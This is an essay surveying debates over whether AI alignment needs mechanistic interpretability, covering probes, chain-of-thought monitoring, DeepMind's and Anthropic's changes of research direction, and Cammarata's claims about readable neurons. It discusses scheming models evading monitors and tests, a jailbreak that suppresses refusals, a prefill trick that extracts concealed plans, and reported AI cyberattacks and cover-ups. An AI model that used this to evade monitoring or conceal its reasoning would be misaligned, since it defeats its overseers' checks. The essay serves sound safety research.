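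Researchers can test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with the behavior described and measuring how much of the network's performance survives. The scale might run from 0% for a crude predictor based on word frequencies to 100% for the original model. Greenblatt roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 would score about 98% if GPT-4 were 100%. An explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what weaker and less dangerous models can also do. He thought an explanation would need to recover about 99%. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small that stops the model from needlessly repeating earlier words. His students could explain 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

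Nanda found the argument compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He suspected that GPT-4 is better mainly because it gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, so researchers might study those cases directly. But he accepted that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require about 99.9%.

Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation could rule out scheming, because it might be an enormous program in which every part made sense but the parts interacted in ways nobody foresaw. Even if the field did well, he thought its evidence was unlikely to lower his odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. That reduction would still be very useful, since a developer who gave the bookkeeping system a 10% chance of scheming would lower that estimate to about 1.1%. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that interpretability could guarantee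 a system isn't scheming, but an interpretability audit could still be much more informative than tests a schemer can pass. He was describing what might be possible with better tools than those that existed.

He thought showing that a model is deceptive could be much easier than showing that it isn't. Interpretability might help investigators construct inputs that lead a deceptive model to attempt a takeover. Oliver Habryka, another participant, suggested asking a model an innocuous question and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception fire. Greenblatt replied that a simple probe would work better, and Shlegeris thought it might be enough to ask the model questions. Greenblatt's probe would still use the model's internals, but it wouldn't require a mechanistic understanding of them.

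Shlegeris also explained why models deliberately trained to scheme are a poor test of such tools. If the testers restrict how another team may train these models, the models may be easier to catch than a natural schemer. If the testers allow any method, the team can train its models to defeat the tools, and may succeed even against tools that would have caught a natural schemer. Behavioural tests have the same problem, since the team could also train a model to pass them.

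### Studying networks at a higher level

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has objected to mechanistic work for longer than most. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field's problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, with no heading for interpretability. Hendrycks explained that they had avoided a broad call for interpretability and chosen narrower transparency problems that seemed more tractable and neglected, such as making models honest and detecting abilities that emerge unexpectedly. He was still open to looking inside networks, and said in a later list of research areas that work on honest AI might include analysing a model's internal representations to find out what it treats as true.

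He developed the objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for the site AI Frontiers. Neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with patterns across the whole network.

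They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation will tend to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the cases where a system is dangerous.

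This is a good argument against a brief explanation of everything about a model, but an inspector may want to know only one thing. In the discussion of *Cars and Elephants*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger (Krueger, 2022), Greenblatt had argued that people don't need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some signal about whether it is lying. Krueger replied that they probably do. He thought Greenblatt's claim assumed that networks consist of fairly simple and separate circuits, which he doubted.

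Potts thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of understanding neural networks. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. But a network is closed only while it runs on its own. Segerie and Krueger both noted that a deployed system can use things outside itself, as a person uses notes or a recipe. An inspector who understood every weight would still not know what information those outside things contain.

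Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's disappointing results. *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision, hardly changed in one test when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to perform one task, but their explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind has since given them lower priority, which supports the doubts Segerie had about them in 2023. Some of these results come from neighbouring fields, since a saliency map explains a decision by parts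 of the input rather than by the network's computations. The rest are evidence that mechanistic interpretability is hard, but they don't show that alignment can do without it.

For that, Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on their alternative, *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty and uses them to steer the model. Hendrycks, who helped develop the method, reports that it has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. If so, Segerie's 2023 doubt that steering offered much more than clever prompting is out of date. The method's success would show that alignment doesn't need mechanistic explanations. But because the method reads and changes activations, its success would leave open whether alignment needs white-box methods. Underspecification is also a problem here, because a pattern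 that matches honesty in every example researchers have tried may not match it in a system that has learned to deceive them.

### Four other routes

Critics of the claim that alignment requires mechanistic interpretability name several methods that don't require interpreting a network's mechanisms. They use each method to dispute a different step in the argument for that claim.

- *Better training data and objectives* aim to stop bad aims from arising. Segerie preferred systems trained on human writing to agents trained from scratch by trial and error, and wanted developers to reward sound steps of reasoning as well as good results. This denies that training must leave safe and dangerous networks with the same record.
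- *Human oversight assisted by AI* uses other models to find flaws that a person would miss. An assistant could compare the bookkeeping system's ledgers with bank statements before the accountant approves them. This denies that good behaviour must remain weak evidence, since a better-informed judge is harder to fool.
- *Behavioural testing* uses people and AI systems to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and checks whether its answers stay consistent when the questions change. It denies that a system with bad aims will manage to behave well in every test. The system has to succeed every time, while the testers need to catch it only once.
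- *Reading written reasoning* means monitoring the chain of thought that a model produces before it acts. Segerie argued that the first human-level systems won't be able to plan a takeover in a single pass through the network, so they will have to write some of the plan down. This denies that the internals are the only remaining source of evidence.

None of these is clearly sufficient. Segerie's own appendix contains a warning about adversarial testing. Redwood Research trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries, then spent months finding examples that fooled it and training it on them. On ordinary examples, the share of injuries it missed fell from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people using a rewriting tool still needed only 26 minutes to find a new example that fooled it, up from 13 minutes before the additional training.

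Segerie didn't want civilisation to depend on using one AI system to interpret a more powerful one. He gave a 60% chance that advanced systems would reason in text that people can follow reasonably well, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, gave it 20%. Models have so far kept reasoning in writing, as Segerie expected, but whether that writing reflects what drives their behaviour is a separate empirical question.

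Using several methods together helps less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose oversight, testing and monitoring each catch 60% of schemers. Together they catch about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if their misses are independent, but only 60% if the same schemers escape all three. The second case is a real danger because all three methods depend on what the system chooses to say or do, and a system that recognises one may well recognise the others. Preventing bad aims during training would avoid this problem, but only if developers have some reason to believe it worked.

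### Confidence from a theory of training

Krueger suggested that people could become justifiably confident in a system through a principled understanding of how to train it, through empirical work, or through a combination of these with mechanistic interpretability. His post had compared two ways of getting a safe vehicle, repairing a broken car and studying a healthy elephant to make it safe to ride. The car stands for systems that engineers build from parts they understand, and the elephant for a trained neural network. Krueger asked why, if networks contain simple principles that people can recognise, it should be easier to extract them than to build them in from the start.

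John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that nobody has a car, or even understands the mechanics and chemistry needed to build an engine, and that people study the elephant to learn those principles. Krueger replied that this makes interpretability harder, because researchers then have to use it to learn the principles of intelligence as well as to find out what a particular network is doing. He also admitted that his alternatives might not give people as much confidence as they would like, and took this as a reason to work on governance.

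The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended interpretability against Segerie on similar grounds. He thought Segerie was wrong to judge new science by listing its likely uses, because major breakthroughs create possibilities that people can't imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo considered interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thought would be necessary to make AI safe by design.

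Segerie answered that the same defence would protect almost any line of research. He thought that choosing between research programmes required examining their specific benefits, difficulties and harms. Ngo then offered a narrower test, that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments. He thought interpretability had all of these. This answers Segerie's objection, because many fields would fail the test. But it is an argument for doing interpretability research and doesn't show that alignment depends on it. If nobody can foresee what interpretability will be good for, we also can't know in advance that alignment will require it.

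Another participant objected that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work on the theory directly, and suggested the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical account of how very wide networks learn. This theory treats the overall mix of functions that the neurons compute as fixed during training, so it is hard to use it to explain the network that learned to represent an Othello board. Neurons that detect the state of the board would be extremely rare before training. Theorists might eventually do without evidence from interpretability, but researchers knew about this failure only because they had looked inside the network.

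### Harm to safety, and the need for it later

Segerie also worried that interpretability might make AI more dangerous by speeding up capabilities progress. The discovery of induction heads had already helped researchers design better architectures. Researchers had also made models run faster with a method closely related to the *logit lens*, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. He expected such uses to come more easily than safety uses, because engineers have clear measures of performance but not of safety.

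Potts unintentionally supports this point. To show that interpretability leads to improvements, he lists a record-setting image classifier from 2013, language-model architectures inspired by induction heads, better vision models and methods that let models handle much longer texts. He also mentions better steering, but most of his examples are gains in capability. Neither he nor Segerie estimates how much interpretability sped up these gains, so the size of the harm is unknown. We also can't infer from the harm whether alignment needs interpretability, since a dangerous tool can still be necessary.

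Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems to attack it and expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he thinks behavioural tests will inevitably begin to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. He offers no evidence for when that will happen, but on this view alignment can do without interpretability today and still come to depend on it later. Segerie preferred not to build systems that dangerous yet, but to wait a couple of decades and then reconsider.

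## The case for settling for partial understanding

Potts expects people to need interpretability once behavioural tests begin to fail, but Neel Nanda doubts that it will be reliable enough by then. In 2025 he argued that current research, whether on interpretability or behavioural testing, will not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He wanted interpretability research to continue anyway, because a method that often fails can still lower the risk.

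Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one, because a deceptive system can fake its answers more easily than its computations. He now calls this reasoning "an isolated demand for rigor", because it means rejecting black-box methods for flaws as serious as interpretability's own. He was responding to Amodei, who hoped that researchers could succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Nanda later softened his criticism because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that no other method could be reliable.

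### Why reliability may be out of reach

Suppose investigators search the bookkeeping system for signs that it plans to embezzle and find nothing. The system may be honest, or they may have missed something. To rule that out, they would have to show that the part they can't explain is too small to contain a plan to deceive, and nobody knows how small that is. In a model with a trillion weights, an explanation that covered 99.9% of them would leave out a billion, about eight times as many as GPT-2 Small has. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects anyone to understand enough of a model to make this argument. Like Greenblatt, he is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

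Nanda is pessimistic partly because models are messy. They seem to have some clean structure that people can interpret, along with a long tail of special rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. Researchers also have no known correct answer to check an explanation against, so they have to judge it by indirect measures and may not notice what it leaves out.

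Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, lists more specific obstacles:

- Superposition can spread a feature over several layers, so researchers who study one layer at a time may never see all of it.
- Sparse autoencoders leave an error when they rewrite a model's activations. Larger ones find concepts in what smaller ones left over, so the error contains real information, and it shows no sign of going away.
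- Networks partly repair themselves. When researchers disable a component to see what it does, other components may take over some of its work and make it look less important than it is.
- Models increasingly work by writing long chains of thought and using tools over many steps. An explanation of a single pass through the network covers only a small part of that process.

Building networks to be readable from the start would avoid some of this, but the team saw no sign that it would become cheap enough to use for the most capable models.

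None of these obstacles proves that full reverse engineering is impossible, and the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata has since disputed that networks are so tangled. He claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Nanda also limits his forecast to what human researchers will achieve without a major change in methods. He doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI systems could achieve working on interpretability, and he thinks such an effort could well happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

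Nanda's more general argument would hold even if interpretability tools improved. He thinks it is implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He compares guaranteeing that a neural network isn't deceptive to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Carlsmith has no such guarantee about his best friend, yet his confidence in that friend still seems well founded. Someone who accepts Nanda's comparison can therefore hope for justified trust in an AI system, though people have long experience with one another and none with superintelligence.

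Nanda thinks developers could refuse to build superintelligence, use less capable AI systems to research better safeguards for it, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards. Most of his case concerns the systems that come before it. These may be powerful enough to be very dangerous and very useful, but they should be far easier to evaluate and control. A safeguard that works on them is worth having even if it fails on later systems.

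### What partial understanding can do

Nanda entered the field hoping for much more. Olah's work on image models had impressed him, as had his own analysis of a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock). From its weights, he found that the network had learned to use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. It seemed possible that researchers could work out everything important in a large model this way. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it is "a medium big deal".

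The uses he has in mind, such as monitoring a deployed model, don't require full understanding. A monitor has to run whenever the model does, so one that costs as much to run as the model doubles the developer's bill. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it is cheap enough to run on every request. When it flags a request, the developer can run a more expensive check, such as having another model read the chain of thought.

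Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests, for example by stopping a model from recognising that it is being tested or by showing that it failed a test of dangerous abilities on purpose. It may also help after a model has done something alarming. If a model leaves a serious security hole in important monitoring code, the cause may be malice or confusion. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that people won't respond properly unless someone can give a rigorous account of what happened and why. An unreliable tool can still suggest explanations for investigators to check by other means.

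Researchers have even extracted a concept that people lacked, passing a chess version of the test that Filan had proposed for Go. A team led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim found chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters, including former world champions, could not. The team then taught the grandmasters one of AlphaZero's strategic concepts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this is the only example he knows of, that it took a lot of work, and that chess is easier than other subjects in many ways. The result shows that such concepts can sometimes be extracted, but we can't infer much from it about whether researchers could do the same for a language model's plans.

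### Why different errors matter

Nanda thinks interpretability is worth adding to other methods even if it is no more accurate than they are, as long as its errors are different. Suppose one monitor reads the bookkeeping system's chain of thought and another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of attempts to falsify a ledger. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts if their errors are independent, and 10% if they fail on the same cases. More generally, if each monitor misses a share m of attempts and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

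m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5%.

The value of an extra monitor therefore depends on how well it handles the cases that the existing one misses. Suppose a developer already has a chain-of-thought monitor that misses 10% of attempts and can add one more monitor. A second chain-of-thought monitor also catches 90% of all attempts, but only a fifth of those that the first one misses. A probe catches just half of all attempts, but its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The second chain-of-thought monitor would lower the share of missed attempts from 10% to 8%, while the probe would lower it to 5%, so the probe is the better addition despite being less accurate. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest ledgers, two independent monitors will flag almost 2%.

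These figures assume that every monitor examines every case. Nanda suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which a probe runs first and the expensive monitor examines only what the probe flags. An attempt then escapes if either of them misses it, so two independent monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 19% (1 − 0.9²). The developer can reduce this by making the probe more sensitive. If the probe flagged a tenth of all ledgers and missed only 1% of attempts, the two monitors would together miss about 11%, and the expensive one would examine only a tenth of the ledgers. This saves a lot of money, but it doesn't catch more attempts than running the expensive monitor on everything.

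A model's activations might reveal what its outputs don't, because training mostly rewards a model for what it says and does. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about research in which a jailbreak could get a model to help with a harmful request, even though the model's earlier layers still represented the request as harmful. The jailbreak only stopped this from leading to a refusal, so a probe on those layers could still detect the harm. Wiblin quoted a success rate of 99.9%, and Nanda warned that listeners would be more impressed than they should be. The probe detected that the user wanted something harmful, not that the model did, and attackers had not yet had much chance to try to defeat it.

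A probe can also share the blind spots of other methods. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and if they can't recognise a subtle fraud in a ledger, they will label it as honest and may teach the probe to do the same. Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it also applies to probes. Nanda also accepts that a capable system could learn to make its computations unreadable to the available tools. Developers can estimate how much two monitors' errors overlap, but only from attempts they know about, and they are least likely to know about those that escape both.

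For the same reason, a collection of imperfect monitors may never be highly reliable. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss only 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's rough standard. But if no available tool can detect 2% of attempts, the combined miss rate will never fall below 2%, however many monitors the developer adds.

### How Google DeepMind's team changed course

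Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. It judged them by how closely they reproduced the original activations with a limited number of features. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether its goal was achievable, because a perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but nobody knew how useful a smaller error was. The team learned more when it tried using the autoencoders for specific tasks. They were good at finding things nobody was looking for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

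Google DeepMind's team now starts from a goal that would help powerful AI go well, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a *proxy task* that researchers can measure on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers should choose a task only if success on it would make them more confident that they are getting closer to the goal. A proxy task can also test an explanation. If a single direction in activation space controls refusals, as the team claims, a model should comply with harmful requests once researchers remove that direction.

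Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting any closer to the goal. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. One commenter worried that current models are also too easy to trick. Starting a model's answer with "My secret plan is" can make it reveal things it would otherwise conceal, but a more capable model might expect this. The commenter therefore wanted researchers to train models to expect such tricks and then test their tools on those models. The team generally prefers to study ordinary models, because artificial ones may have quirks that don't generalise. This makes the results more realistic, but ordinary models can't serve as a proxy for a system that deceives better than any that exists.

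The team also wants researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or steering, and to develop complicated ones only when these fail. For example, Anthropic's researchers used a steering direction taken from one pair of prompts to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Nanda's team read Gemini's chain of thought and clarified the prompt, and found that the model's apparent resistance to shutdown was confusion.

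An interpretability team succeeded in the Gemini case, but the case supports Segerie's view that other methods are often enough. The team says its current proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It includes methods that use a model's internals without explaining them, and methods that explain a model's behaviour without using its internals. A success for pragmatic interpretability therefore doesn't always show that white-box methods work, let alone that mechanistic explanation does.

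The team changed course partly because progress towards full reverse engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. Models had also begun to show behaviour that earlier researchers could only discuss in theory, including hints of scheming and recognition of tests, which gave researchers more to study in experiments. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five years. But it thinks regular feedback would help researchers learn faster even if they had twenty years.

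### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking a model down into interpretable components and describing how they work together to produce its behaviour. Over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise, describing them at several levels of abstraction.

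One reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers will need monitors that read activations. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect future models' alignment.

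Both teams have stopped treating full reverse engineering as their main goal, but they have kept their skill at working with a model's internals and still do some research out of curiosity. Google DeepMind's team limits such research more strictly. It aims to check after two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, and to look for a proxy task that would confirm the findings. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey found such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. Anthropic also has a much shorter horizon than Google DeepMind's ten years. A project that needs five years of groundwork could fit within Google DeepMind's horizon, but at Anthropic it would have to count as basic science.

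Google DeepMind's team changed its approach partly because full reverse engineering had made too little progress, which is evidence that the ambitious form of interpretability is hard to achieve. Lindsey's point about monitoring is evidence that alignment may need white-box methods sooner than Segerie expected. In 2025 Nanda considered chain-of-thought monitoring an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer, but the trend Lindsey describes makes this less certain. Still, a developer could respond to that trend with a probe that works without a mechanistic explanation, so the trend isn't a reason to return to full reverse engineering.

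### Whether partial measures amount to giving up

Richard Ngo had argued against Segerie that nobody can foresee the uses of major breakthroughs, and he repeated this objection in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post. He thought that asking how research will have an impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Ngo also complained that much of the AI safety field was no longer trying to solve alignment, and at first said it had given up. He thought pragmatic interpretability was another step in that direction, though a more principled one than much of the other work he had in mind.

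The team had anticipated some of this. It accepted that it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, but it still wanted to make powerful AI go well and thought the new approach served that goal better. Its members disagreed about how much of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but agreed that some of it should. They were trying to influence what the next researcher to join the field would do, and thought too many researchers already preferred basic science. If they are wrong about that balance, Ngo's objection is serious, and they admitted they found it hard to judge how crowded the ambitious work was.

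Shah replied that many people believe partial measures can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Nanda agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought partial measures could together greatly reduce the risk. A new paradigm might achieve more, or it might waste a lot of time. If ten partial measures each removed 10% of the remaining risk, 35% of it would be left (0.9^10), and a 20% chance of catastrophe would fall to about 7%. As with monitors, the total reduction would be much smaller if all ten helped only in the same easy cases.

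Ngo clarified that he saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Pragmatic interpretability was, at least nominally, engineering to make models better aligned, but he worried that in practice it would mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and the leaders of AI companies. A tool that stops models from behaving differently when tested could be used for either purpose. He also thought that if a scientific approach works, people will know in advance that it will, whereas engineering involves "getting lucky". Shah accepted that developers might not be able to tell beforehand that they had solved the problem, but he still thought that chain-of-thought monitoring, better human oversight or interpretability of reasoning models could prevent a catastrophe.

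Shah was surprised that Ngo put the probability of catastrophe below 50%. He pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle. A measure that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.5%. Someone who thinks success is roughly as likely as failure should therefore expect many measures to help. Shah could think of a few reasons this conclusion might be wrong, such as that people can barely tell which measures are improvements, but he found them unlikely.

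Ngo's view is closest to that last possibility. He was unsure whether most alignment work, including training models on human feedback and testing them for dangerous behaviour, does more good than harm. Only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how intelligent agents reason and choose, seemed robustly good to him. Shah answered that almost any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, so that risk is not enough reason to reject engineering work. Ngo also prefers methods that people can know in advance will work, which is close to asking for the guarantee that Nanda thinks no method can give.

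## The case that networks are more readable than was thought

Google DeepMind's team has given up on full reverse engineering, but some researchers think it is still achievable. In October 2026, one of the people who first described neural networks as tangled argued that the field had misread its own evidence. If he is right, interpretability is easier than Shah or Nanda assumed, though this wouldn't show how much alignment depends on it.

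### The older hope, and Leo Gao's defence of it

Mechanistic interpretability began when Chris Olah and his colleagues tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, neuron by neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock to this work, and superposition became the leading explanation for them. Hopes revived when researchers used AI systems to label combinations of neurons in a network with only 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, according to the essay *The Story So Far*, the field was confused and miserable again. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of what networks contain might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". This would be a serious problem for an audit, because investigators couldn't tell how much they had missed.

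Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which shows the state of the whole program and quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know he was making. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing out a few values learns little from each attempt and can easily be misled. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. He also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, and developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

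Nanda's team had complained that its scores for sparse autoencoders did little to show whether it was getting closer to its goal. Gao thinks ambitious research can have good measures of progress. Researchers can take the replacement test that Greenblatt discussed with Nanda and apply it to a feature's activations. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

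His evidence of progress comes from circuits. The GPT-2 Small circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John" contains more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and the researchers who found it in 2022 didn't try to explain the neurons. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also used a somewhat stricter test, in which they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over text of all kinds. The test is stricter because averages over similar sentences can carry information about the task, such as the fact that a name comes next, and make a circuit look more complete than it is.

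But his team found these circuits in new models it had trained to have few connections, and most of the other neurons in those models are much harder to interpret. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. He next wants to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, which he hopes would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

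One commenter doubted that "full understanding" is achievable. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach because the model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. If the person may look up details, they still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. And if a good heuristic argument is enough, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter replied that pragmatic tools become less useful as developers optimise against them, whereas real understanding would let developers correct the cause of a fault. This commenter thought a research agenda should count as promising if it might produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. That standard is reasonable for funding science, but it is little help to a developer who expects to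 build a dangerous system in two years.

### What the cat-and-car neuron detects

Gao's team trains special networks because ordinary ones are hard to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, thinks ordinary networks are readable as they are, though he calls his essay of 15 October 2026 a working hypothesis. He studied InceptionV1 with Olah and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, so he is criticising evidence he helped to produce.

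His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Introductions to the subject have used it for years to explain polysemantic neurons. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no feature that would explain the neuron's response. Cammarata looked at the images again and noticed that they share a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it.

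Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified on 30 October that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. So the combination isn't arbitrary, but an inspector who sees the neuron fire still has to consult other neurons to tell whether the network has recognised a cat or a car.

Others had suspected that some polysemantic neurons have a single meaning that researchers miss. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The examples would look unrelated to that person, even though the direction represents one quantity. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people easily find common themes after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that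 responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that the link is that Italy produces all of them. A reader could probably find a similar link for almost any list, so an explanation of a neuron needs to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

Cammarata's other correction is less well known but more relevant to superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. Overlapping features are useful only if later layers can recover them, as they do in the toy network with cats, cars and clocks. He and Olah never published a second example, and he knows of nobody else who has.

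### Recursive generalization

If a neuron has several meanings because of superposition, many other combinations of meanings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher who knows one of the meanings can infer very little about the others. In that case, researchers have to separate the meanings before they can study the network.

Cammarata's alternative is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then adds related ones, which lead to others in turn. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but anybody who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated. In another language model he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the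 Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too. If most neurons are like this, researchers can study them directly and use each meaning they find to look for the next.

The two theories make different predictions about smaller networks. Superposition predicts that they will combine more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

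Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He attributes this to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made those layers look even less interpretable. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help the deeper layers learn. When he made these changes without altering the network's size or training data, he found that 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable. He calls the modified network the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

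This is his best evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mess, because any shortage remained after the mess was gone. It's less clear how well it applies to language models, which have to represent far more than image classifiers. The evidence also depends on his judgement of what is easily interpretable.

### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two figures. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, have "one main job". The two figures are for different models, are counts of different things, and are based on different standards.

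In the 2023 project described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the model's 307,200 neurons and then scored how well it accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The 1.7% figure is the most favourable of the project's measures. GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, so a low score might reflect a bad explanation rather than an incomprehensible neuron.

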